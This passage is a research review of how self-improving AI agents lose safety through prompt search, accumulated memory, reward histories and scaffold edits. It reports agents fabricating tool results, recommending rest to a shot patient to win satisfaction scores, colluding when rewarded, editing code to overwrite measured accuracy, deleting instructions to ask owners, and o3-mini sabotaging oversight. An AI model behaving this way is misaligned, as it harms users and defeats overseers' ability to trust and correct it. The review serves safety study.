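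The same model refused 46.3% of the requests before the memory experiment but only 36.3% before the AFlow search. This 10-point gap, present before any optimization, is a third the size of the drop after AFlow. It probably reflects differences between the starting prompts, which again suggests that refusals on this benchmark are sensitive to wording.

Shao and colleagues also tested whether memory makes agents less willing to admit failure. They gave agents 30 tasks that required a tool, with the tools disabled. When the agents had about 1,300 stored plans from earlier research tasks, the share of tasks in which they invented a result rose from 63.3% to 73.3% for Qwen3-Coder-480B and from 60.0% to 70.0% for GPT-4.1. Each increase is only three tasks, so the evidence is weak. In this case, though, the scoring is a plausible reason for the change, because an invented answer can sometimes pass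 and an honest report of failure cannot.

Their other experiments provide less evidence about prompt search. Safety also fell in agents that trained their own weights. In tests of agents that build or adopt tools, eight models produced unsafe results in an average of 65.5% of 25 cases, and no model refused more than 7.3% of software projects with hidden malicious code. These tests included no measurement from before the agents acquired their tools, so they show that the systems were unsafe but not that they had become less safe.

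### Agents that learn from their ratings

Memory can also record which actions earned high ratings. In 40 test cases, Shao and colleagues gave agents for sales, customer service, medicine and finance a history of six past interactions and the success rate of each possible action. In the history for one medical case, users almost always gave angry ratings when sent to the emergency room and were almost always pleased when reassured. A new user then reported having been shot in the chest. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended rest and steady breathing, and explained that this action was the most likely to earn a high satisfaction score.

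In one run, the automatic judge rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's response unsafe in 39 of the 40 cases and GPT-5's in 14. Without the histories, none of the seven models gave an unsafe response. When the models were told to use memory only for reference, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

These cases resemble obedience to a bad objective more than a gradual loss of values. The system prompt defines success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, and the researchers wrote the histories by hand to make the harmful action look best. Some models still put safety first when the danger was obvious. In a similar gunshot case, Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call emergency services and said that medical ethics had to override the satisfaction score.

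The refund agent described earlier built up its own history over 100 simulated rounds of customer service, with Qwen2.5-72B playing both customer and agent. Shao and colleagues tested the agent on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable at first but collapsed at round 60, shortly after it received a high rating for an unreasonable refund. A single rewarded mistake seems to have been enough to cause the collapse. But with only one simulated history and ten test queries, we can't tell how often this would happen or whether round 60 is typical.

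It is also unclear how closely the ratings resembled those of ordinary customers. Shao and colleagues print an evaluator prompt that gives a sales representative a high score only for lying about a drone. If the refund simulation used a similar rule, it rewarded bad behaviour directly.

### Experience from harmless tasks in seven models

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience of harmless tasks alone can lower an agent's safety. Their agents used simulated websites or carried out household tasks, and stored short lessons from each run. For each new task, the system added the three most relevant lessons to the context and left the weights unchanged.

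In the first set of experiments, the agents used Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts reusable procedures from past runs into a memory that then stays fixed. The table shows attack success rates before and after adding this memory. BrowserART and Agent-SafetyBench test web agents, while SafeAgentBench tests household agents.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
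| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

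All 21 figures rose, by an average of 11.9 points on BrowserART, 3.4 on Agent-SafetyBench and 7.7 on SafeAgentBench. Increases this consistent across models are unlikely to be due to chance. The increases are smaller than the one Shao and colleagues found with AFlow, though the benchmarks differ.

Zhao and colleagues think the agents learn to act because a successful run contains steps for getting something done and almost nothing about when to stop. To check this, they read cases in which added experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Some lessons from that experience described a generic procedure, such as opening something and then placing an object inside. Others described steps that are harmless in most tasks but dangerous in some, such as lighting a fire.

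In a third group of cases, formatting errors had previously stopped the agent from completing the task, and the experience mainly helped it produce output in the right format. These cases show greater competence rather than less reluctance. They made up at most 17% of the BrowserART cases for any model, but between 18% and 39% of the SafeAgentBench cases. The main results count only successful attacks, so they overstate the loss of reluctance, especially on SafeAgentBench's household tasks.

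The second set of experiments used ReasoningBank, a system that keeps adding lessons as the agent works. Zhao and colleagues measured safety every 20 steps. Attack success rose sharply at the start and then stayed high, and it did not return to its original level in any of the seven models. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety declined further. Retrieving more lessons per task also made GPT-4o less safe, although each lesson was harmless by itself.

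They also tested whether the longer context caused the increase by replacing the lessons with an equal length of extra system instructions. On average across five models, attack success on BrowserART was 41.2% at the start, 53.4% with the lessons and 42.6% with the longer instructions. On SafeAgentBench, the averages were 23.3%, 29.9% and 22.7%. Length therefore explains little or none of the increase. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-32B's internal activity, the lessons influenced the model's output more than the replacement text did, as we would expect if their content mattered.

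This control addresses one alternative explanation but does not isolate the effect of selection. The control instructions only add a little detail about the existing setup. Unlike the lessons, they do not come from the agent's own runs and contain no advice on how to carry out the task. Task advice from a manual might therefore lower safety just as much as the lessons do.

In their last experiment, which bears more directly on whether a search would select against refusals, Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the memory of harmless ones. When that experience showed the agent carrying out the harmful tasks, GPT-4o became even less safe. When it showed the agent refusing, alone or mixed with examples of compliance, attack success rose much less, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. A search that compared these memories on harmless tasks alone would therefore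 reject the ones that preserved refusals. This is an example of the negative relation between reluctance and score that the selection argument needs. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop in completed tasks to needless refusals, so a memory that taught the agent to refuse more precisely might avoid it.

### When the history rewards breaking a rule

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested whether giving agents a growing history of actions and rewards could override a habit the researchers had trained. In one experiment, the habit was using a coding tool on mathematics problems. The agent lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The agent worked through up to five easy problems before the researchers tested it on hard ones.

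On an easy problem that the model can solve either way, skipping the tool earns 1.0 point and using it earns 0.5, so the agent learns from the history to skip the tool. On a hard problem, using the tool increases the expected score if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The table shows results on the hard problems.

| Model | Tool use, no history → five easy problems | Accuracy, no history → five easy problems |
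|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The two models trained to use the tool started with higher accuracy than the original Qwen model, but had lower accuracy once the context contained five easy problems.

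However, a search that tested the two contexts on hard problems would have kept the empty history, because the GRPO model's average reward per hard problem, after deducting points for tool use, fell from about 2.47 points to 1.97. The damage came from learning on one kind of task and then working on another. A prompt optimized on easy examples faces the same danger, but this mechanism is different from selection.

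In another experiment by Han and colleagues, eight agents that had been trained against collusion chose whether to collude in each of three rounds. Colluders gained 20% if enough agents colluded and lost 20% otherwise, while the rest kept what they had. Every agent saw what the others had done. Collusion spread over the three rounds when two or four colluders were enough, but declined and often nearly disappeared when six or eight were needed. In one run with a threshold of four, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

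The same kind of history thus weakened the trained behaviour when breaking the rule was rewarded, and strengthened it when breaking the rule failed. This supports the view that whether the behaviour weakens or strengthens depends on the score. But in the cases where collusion spread, the rewards were designed to favour it, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary tasks reward breaking a trained rule. Some histories also don't weaken trained behaviour. In a bargaining game, a model trained to stick to its assigned side kept doing so through six rounds, while the original model broke its role increasingly often.

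### Selection or a change of context

AFlow is the only experiment among these in which a program compared complete alternatives by their task scores and kept the best. In their survey, Lin and colleagues make a similar distinction, counting a system as self-evolving only if some signal of success guides its changes, which excludes systems that simply add every interaction to a memory. The memory systems that Shao and Zhao's teams tested fall between the two, because feedback shapes what the agent stores, but no program compares alternative versions of the memory to choose which one to use.

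In terms of the Price equation, a system with one memory has only one candidate, so the selection term is zero and the whole change in reluctance comes from the rewriting term. Zhao and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence that text written to help with tasks tends to weaken refusals, but they provide no evidence that choosing by score does. The outcome is equally bad for a developer who wants to keep the refusals, but changing the score would do little to prevent a loss that comes from how the text is written.

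Selection and a change of context may both partly explain the result of the AFlow experiment. Making three attempts and choosing one could lower refusals in any scaffold, even a handwritten one. If workflows that do this also tend to score higher on programming tasks, a search will keep selecting them, and refusals will fall as a side effect.

To find out, Shao and colleagues would need to test the workflows that AFlow rejected, ideally along with unselected scaffolds of the same size. If all the workflows in the search refuse an average of 7% of the requests, the winner's rate of 5.6% is only 1.4 points lower, and nearly all of the 31-point drop comes from what AFlow's language model added to its candidates. If the average is 34%, which the published results also allow, selection accounts for about 28 points.

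The results on 160 requests leave little doubt that this workflow refuses less than the single call did, but it came from one search. Several searches with different random seeds would show whether the drop is typical. If only drift were at work, the winner would refuse less than a typical candidate from its own search about half the time, and the chance of that happening in all ten of ten searches would be about 1 in 1,000. Another team paid 44 dollars for a 20-round AFlow search, and at that price ten searches would cost less than 500 dollars.

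The experiment also needs more base models. Qwen2.5-72B carried out most harmful requests even before the search. The same scaffold can also have opposite effects on different models, as Gringras found for sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4.

Measuring refusals after every round would help identify why they declined. If they fell suddenly when AFlow added the choice among three attempts, that step would be the likely cause. If they fell gradually as the prompts changed, the wording would deserve more attention. Comparing refusals with scores would show whether scores rose in the same rounds that refusals fell.

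Later studies include some of these controls. Zhao and colleagues tested several models, tracked safety over time and controlled for length, but had no rejected candidates for comparison. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, discussed earlier, comes closer because its search kept revisions based on their success on harmless tasks, and unsafe actions rose for all five models after the search. But its control used random skills from a bank the search had already optimized, rather than revisions the search had rejected.

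Safety did not always fall when researchers searched for scaffolds based only on task success. It rose modestly in AgentBreeder, and in Harmony Harness, searching only for working code did not lower security on the tasks used.

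## Whether a loss persists once a search has found it

A lapse does little lasting harm if it disappears with the candidate that showed it. This happens in best-of-N sampling, because the next request starts from the same prompt. But a search over prompts or scaffolds builds each candidate from an earlier one, so an edit that causes a lapse carries over to later candidates until another edit removes or overrides it.

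Later edits often reverse a loss by chance. *DoppelVet* (2026), which proposes a safety check for agents that update themselves, followed such agents for ten generations. With monitoring and rollback switched off, safety degraded at some point in 30.39% of runs but was still degraded at the end in only 7.76%, so about three in four of the affected runs had recovered. Ten generations is a short search, though, and the results from longer ones are less reassuring.

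### Tampering that winning agents inherit

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, audited the published records of five systems. They define tampering as an edit that breaks a condition the improvement process relies on. In their main example, two lines in an otherwise useful change overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it. Dropping required test cases, reading off-limits data and crediting a result to the wrong version also count. They judge an edit by comparing the code before and after it, regardless of what the model intended or whether the edit helped the candidate, so an honest programming mistake can count as tampering.

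Real edits aren't labeled as tampering or legitimate, so Wang and colleagues tested their auditors on planted ones. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write pairs of edits to insert into recorded changes. Each pair had a tampering edit and a legitimate one with the same location and apparent purpose. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model they chose for the audit, found 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the legitimate ones. Sol found 86.7% of the tampering edits but cost about 30 times as much to run.

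The audit covered AFlow, Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS) and three other systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. HyperAgents also lets the search procedure change. ScientistOne automates research and edits its workspace rather than its scaffold.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
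|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Lineage not recorded |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The percentages are rough because one iteration can contain many edits. If the auditor has a 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each legitimate edit, an iteration with 15 of them has a 62% chance of at least one false finding. Ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms than the planted legitimate edits, which were designed to resemble tampering. The auditor also misses about a quarter of planted tampering, which biases the count downward.

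In HyperAgents and DGM, some findings from the first ten iterations remained in the final agents after 80 to 100 iterations. Several of AFlow's final workflows had no findings, but its searches ran for at most 20 iterations.

This persistence doesn't show that tampering helped the agents win. Suppose tampering has no effect on which agents a search selects, and no edit removes it. At the average rates in the table, a HyperAgents lineage of six changes would carry about 5.6 findings, and a DGM lineage of three changes about 3.5. Inheritance alone could therefore produce the observed totals in fairly short lineages. The search also accepts or rejects each change as a whole, so a tampering edit can survive because the same change contains a useful edit.

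To test for selection, a researcher could compare the number of findings per change in winning and rejected lineages. A more direct test would remove the tampering from a winning agent and score it again. If the agent still wins, the tampering was carried along with the changes that made it win and did not cause the win.

The findings also concern integrity failures in code rather than refusals. A missing log entry isn't evidence of whether a model would decline a harmful request. The findings are most relevant to a model's reluctance to cheat, because a model with that reluctance shouldn't write code that falsifies its own score. But an audit that doesn't assess intent can't distinguish cheating from careless programming.

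### A saved permission that outlives the rules

An edit can also be harmless when the search selects it and become unsafe later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this with small programs that act only when they have permission. Language models were told to obey every rule while repeatedly editing the programs to reduce their running costs.

In one example, the original program checks permission before every protected action. An edited version saves the result and checks again only when the version number of the user's token (a digital credential) has changed. The edited program passes every test and is more efficient, because a full check takes 12 units of work and reading the version number takes 1.

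The service then introduces delegated permission, so a user can lose access because the person who granted it has lost theirs. Losing access this way doesn't change the version number of the user's own token, so the edited program keeps acting on a permission that no longer exists, while the original program stops.

A search may keep using an unsafe program because of its old score, even after new tests expose the failure. Zhang and colleagues ran 48 search histories with parts of DGM and OpenEvolve, another evolutionary search system. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the edits. After the rules changed, selection by stored scores kept an unsafe program in 22 histories, even though the archive in each of those histories contained a correct one. In one history, a program from iteration 3 had a stored score of 0.108 but scored zero on the new tests. The search was still choosing it at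 iteration 100, although the archive contained correct programs from iterations 9 and 13.

Zhang and colleagues then refreshed the scores by running the archived programs on the current tests. In the same history, the refreshed scores led to the selection of the program from iteration 13 before the editor had written any new code. Across all 48 histories, refreshing removed every unsafe selection on the tests used in the search. On independent tests with new combinations of events, the number of unsafe programs fell from 25 to 3. One of the three saved a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them, so checking one request could make an outdated decision about another look current.

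A search has to re-test the program it is about to run, as well as the one it is about to edit. In a related experiment with 72 histories, 22 unsafe programs were left in use at the end when the search re-tested only the programs chosen for editing. When it re-tested the programs chosen to run, its own tests found no unsafe programs in use at the end.

All 22 persistent failures in the main experiment came from GPT-5.6 Sol's edits, but Sonnet's edits caused the same problem on a task built with Casbin, a real policy engine. The experiments therefore establish a mechanism, though the failure rate depends heavily on the editor and the task.

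### When every repair fails

Many searches keep the current version if no new candidate passes. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* does this when an edit fails its engineering checks. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, use the same rule and show when adopting a change is sure to raise the average reward. Let $Z$ be the current agent's failure rate, $\lambda$ the smallest contribution that better results on failed tasks make to the average reward, and $\delta$ the largest average change on tasks that previously succeeded. The new agent is better overall if

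$$\lambda > (1-Z)\,\delta .$$

For example, if the agent fails 40% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.05, the improvement on failed tasks must add more than 0.03 to the average reward. The search has to estimate these quantities from samples, and Cai and colleagues require fresh reference data after each adoption because the agent has changed.

Keeping the current agent can't lower the average reward if the tasks and the reward stay the same. But the rule for replacing that agent doesn't cover whether it is acceptable to run, so an agent that has already failed a safety test stays in use if every candidate is rejected.

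Zhang and colleagues isolated this problem using 42 programs that were taking unauthorised actions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 4.5 each proposed two repairs for every program. Both repairs failed for 6 programs with GPT and for 8 with Sonnet. In all 14 cases, the usual rule left the unsafe program running, while returning to the original program ended the unsafe actions. The proposals and tests were identical under both rules, so the difference came only from the rule for what to run next.

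The version the editor starts from also affects how quickly it finds a repair. Three other models, Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder, worked on the same 42 programs for six rounds. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the current version, compared with only 1 when they edited the original. Qwen accounted for most of the difference. AFlow's blank template similarly lets a search start over rather than keep building on a bad version.

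In the experiments' task where programs needed a user's consent, 60 of the 61 changes from a safe program to an unsafe one in a lineage lowered the cost. The unsafe programs then mostly stayed at the same cost, which was unchanged from the previous generation in 564 of the 626 recorded generations with an unsafe program. This fits a loss that enters through selection and persists through inheritance. But the search ranked passing programs by cost, so most replacements would have had a lower cost whether or not they were unsafe.

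### Rolling back and pausing

Rollback ends unsafe behaviour by restoring an earlier version, but that version has to pass the current tests. For each of 72 histories, Zhang and colleagues took the latest program that had passed the old tests and ran it under the new rules. Twenty of these programs were unsafe, and another 15 failed in other ways.

If no earlier version passes, the system can pause until it finds a repair. In 24 further histories, a new rule made every existing program fail, including the original. The editor found a repair after one round in 23 histories and after two in the other. Until then, a search that kept the current version ran an unsafe program, while one that paused took no unauthorised actions but did no work.

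The search could still reduce costs with these precautions in place. Across 288 search histories with rollback to tested versions, every final program was fully correct, and service costs were 43.5% lower than the original program's. A search without rollback that used only half the test categories for the first three generations cut costs by 60.9%, but only 193 of its 288 final programs were fully correct. These savings exclude the cost of testing, which exceeds them if each version handles only one batch of work. With 100 batches per version, the search with rollback reduced the total cost, including testing, by about 35%.

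*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that rollback restores a configuration but doesn't undo the effects of irreversible actions. The survey *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends separate authorisation and spending limits for consequential actions.

Most of this evidence concerns permission rules in Python programs, which may behave differently from a language model's trained reluctance. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing a model's own behaviour when they used simulated airline and retail agents, whose notes and conversation history the search could change. They took saved conversations, added a withdrawal of consent, sometimes followed by neutral dialogue, and recorded the action the agent proposed next. The agents proposed an unauthorised change in 63 of 672 tests before the search and in 57 after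 six generations, so there was no sign that the search made this lapse more common.

### Written safeguards that disappear unnoticed

Natural-language instructions are closer to what a prompt optimizer changes, so in *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) tested scaffolds in which several overlapping instructions guard against the same harm. In one setting, an agent's notes contain another user's password. The scaffold labels each note with its owner and tells the agent to check any credentials in the notes against the user's own, verify the account after login, and never act for anyone else.

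If one of these safeguards is enough to prevent the harm, deleting another causes almost no measurable damage. The search then keeps or rejects the deletion based only on task success, and a series of such deletions can remove the protection entirely. In most of the 411 searches run by So and colleagues, the proposed change in each round was to delete one safeguard. Six searches used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and accepted any change that increased the number of tasks solved, and five of them ended without adequate protection against password misuse.

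Most of these acceptances were due to noise, because the safeguards had little effect on task success. The same rule accepted 36% of edits that changed nothing. A statistical test that required stronger evidence of improvement kept all six scaffolds protected.

But the statistical test failed when a safeguard really did lower the score. In another setting, an agent clearing old data had only three steps per task, and one safeguard told it to ask the owner before deleting anything. DeepSeek solved 30% of harmless tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Across the models tested, the statistical test accepted 15 of 20 proposals to remove the instruction to ask while keeping the other three safeguards. This is direct evidence that a search can select against asking when asking lowers the score, although the researchers proposed the deletions themselves and set the step limit that caused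 asking to lower it.

More testing can make a search more likely to delete the instruction to ask. When that instruction lowered task success by 15 points, searches that used 20 tasks per round kept it in all six scaffolds, while searches that used 40 deleted it from all six. The larger sample made it easier to detect that deleting the instruction improved the score.

A lost safeguard may matter only when the developer changes the model. So and colleagues took scaffolds that were still safe with DeepSeek after the password searches and ran them with the weaker Qwen3-30B. Qwen misused passwords in 30% of runs with scaffolds from the less strict searches and in 0.4% of runs with scaffolds from the search that used a statistical test. With GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the difference between the two groups of scaffolds was only 2.5 percentage points. Stronger models also avoided the harms tested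 on three other benchmarks, so losing the same instruction may matter much less for a capable model.

Three ordinary GEPA runs kept every password rule word for word, but two of the resulting scaffolds also told the agent to log in with the stored credentials. Neither scaffold caused harm with DeepSeek. With Qwen3-30B, they led to misuse in 2 of 40 runs and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none in 80 runs of the original scaffold. The numbers are small, but checking that the rules were still there would have missed the problem.

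### Keeping safeguards outside the search

A developer can prevent a search from deleting a safeguard by putting the safeguard where the search can't edit it. According to So and colleagues, DGM once removed logging that its detector of invented results relied on. *Exo* (2026) guards against this by dividing a scaffold into an editable layer and a protected one. The agent can rewrite its tools, its calls to the model and its procedure for improving itself. The protected layer stores credentials and the history of past runs, and a separate guardian controls when a new version starts.

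*Infinity Machine* (2026) similarly keeps its scoring code and hidden test data out of the agent's reach, and rejects any edit that changes a single byte of a protected file. Shah and Kathrotia add that a new scaffold should never be able to give itself broader access to files, networks or other programs than its parent had.

A protected verifier can still be wrong. *Infinity Machine* reports that two of its own verifiers remained exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them. Testing before adoption can also be unreliable. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), the verdict at selection agreed with results on new tasks only about 56% of the time. Stricter acceptance criteria reduced the number of harmful updates but didn't make the verdicts more accurate.

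Freezing a safeguard's text protects less well than enforcing the safeguard in code. When So and colleagues froze the safety instructions, one search added a tip elsewhere that discouraged "extra profile/account checks". In the setting with three steps per task, freezing only the instruction to ask still kept all six scaffolds protected, but the final scaffolds solved 5 points fewer harmless tasks.

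Code outside the scaffold can enforce a required approval, but it can't easily enforce a refusal that depends on understanding a request, such as declining to help with a weapon described in innocent terms. A prompt found by search could reduce such refusals without changing any protected file. To preserve them, the developer has to test the model's behaviour with the new prompt, and again whenever the model or the rules change.

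### From the system into the weights

Restoring an old prompt reverses erosion in the system only if nobody has trained the model on outputs it produced under the new one. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) already trains a model on its own filtered runs so that it keeps the benefit of a searched scaffold after the scaffold is removed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes how such training could make a shortcut permanent. A searched prompt makes the shortcut more common, selecting among samples makes it more common still, and training on the selected outputs builds it into the weights.

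This could happen quickly. In the earlier example of a pass filter, filtering multiplied the odds of a shortcut on hard tasks by 47.5. If training makes the model reproduce the accepted outputs in the same proportions, each round multiplies the odds by that factor again:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times 47.5^{\,t},$$

where $p_t$ is the shortcut rate after $t$ rounds. The rate rises from 1% to 32% after one round and 96% after two. On easier tasks, where 60% of honest attempts pass, the multiplier is only about 1.6, and two rounds raise the rate to 2.5%. Real training wouldn't copy the proportions exactly, but the example shows why the N-fold limit on best-of-N sampling no longer applies once the winning outputs become training data.

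Other kinds of training can change the weights enough to cause large losses. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% as models trained themselves for 500 steps. Learning a shortcut could also change a model's behavior on other tasks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that o3-mini became more deceptive about its use of tools, and more inclined to sabotage oversight, as it learned to exploit flawed rewards. Neither experiment trained a model on the winners of a prompt or scaffold search, so no one has yet measured how much reluctance such training would remove.

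A developer who trains on winning outputs can reduce the risk by removing those that contain shortcuts or unauthorised actions. But a search for task success may have also discarded examples of the model refusing or asking, because it counted them as failures, and filtering doesn't restore them. The developer would have to add such examples and then test the new weights under the original prompt.
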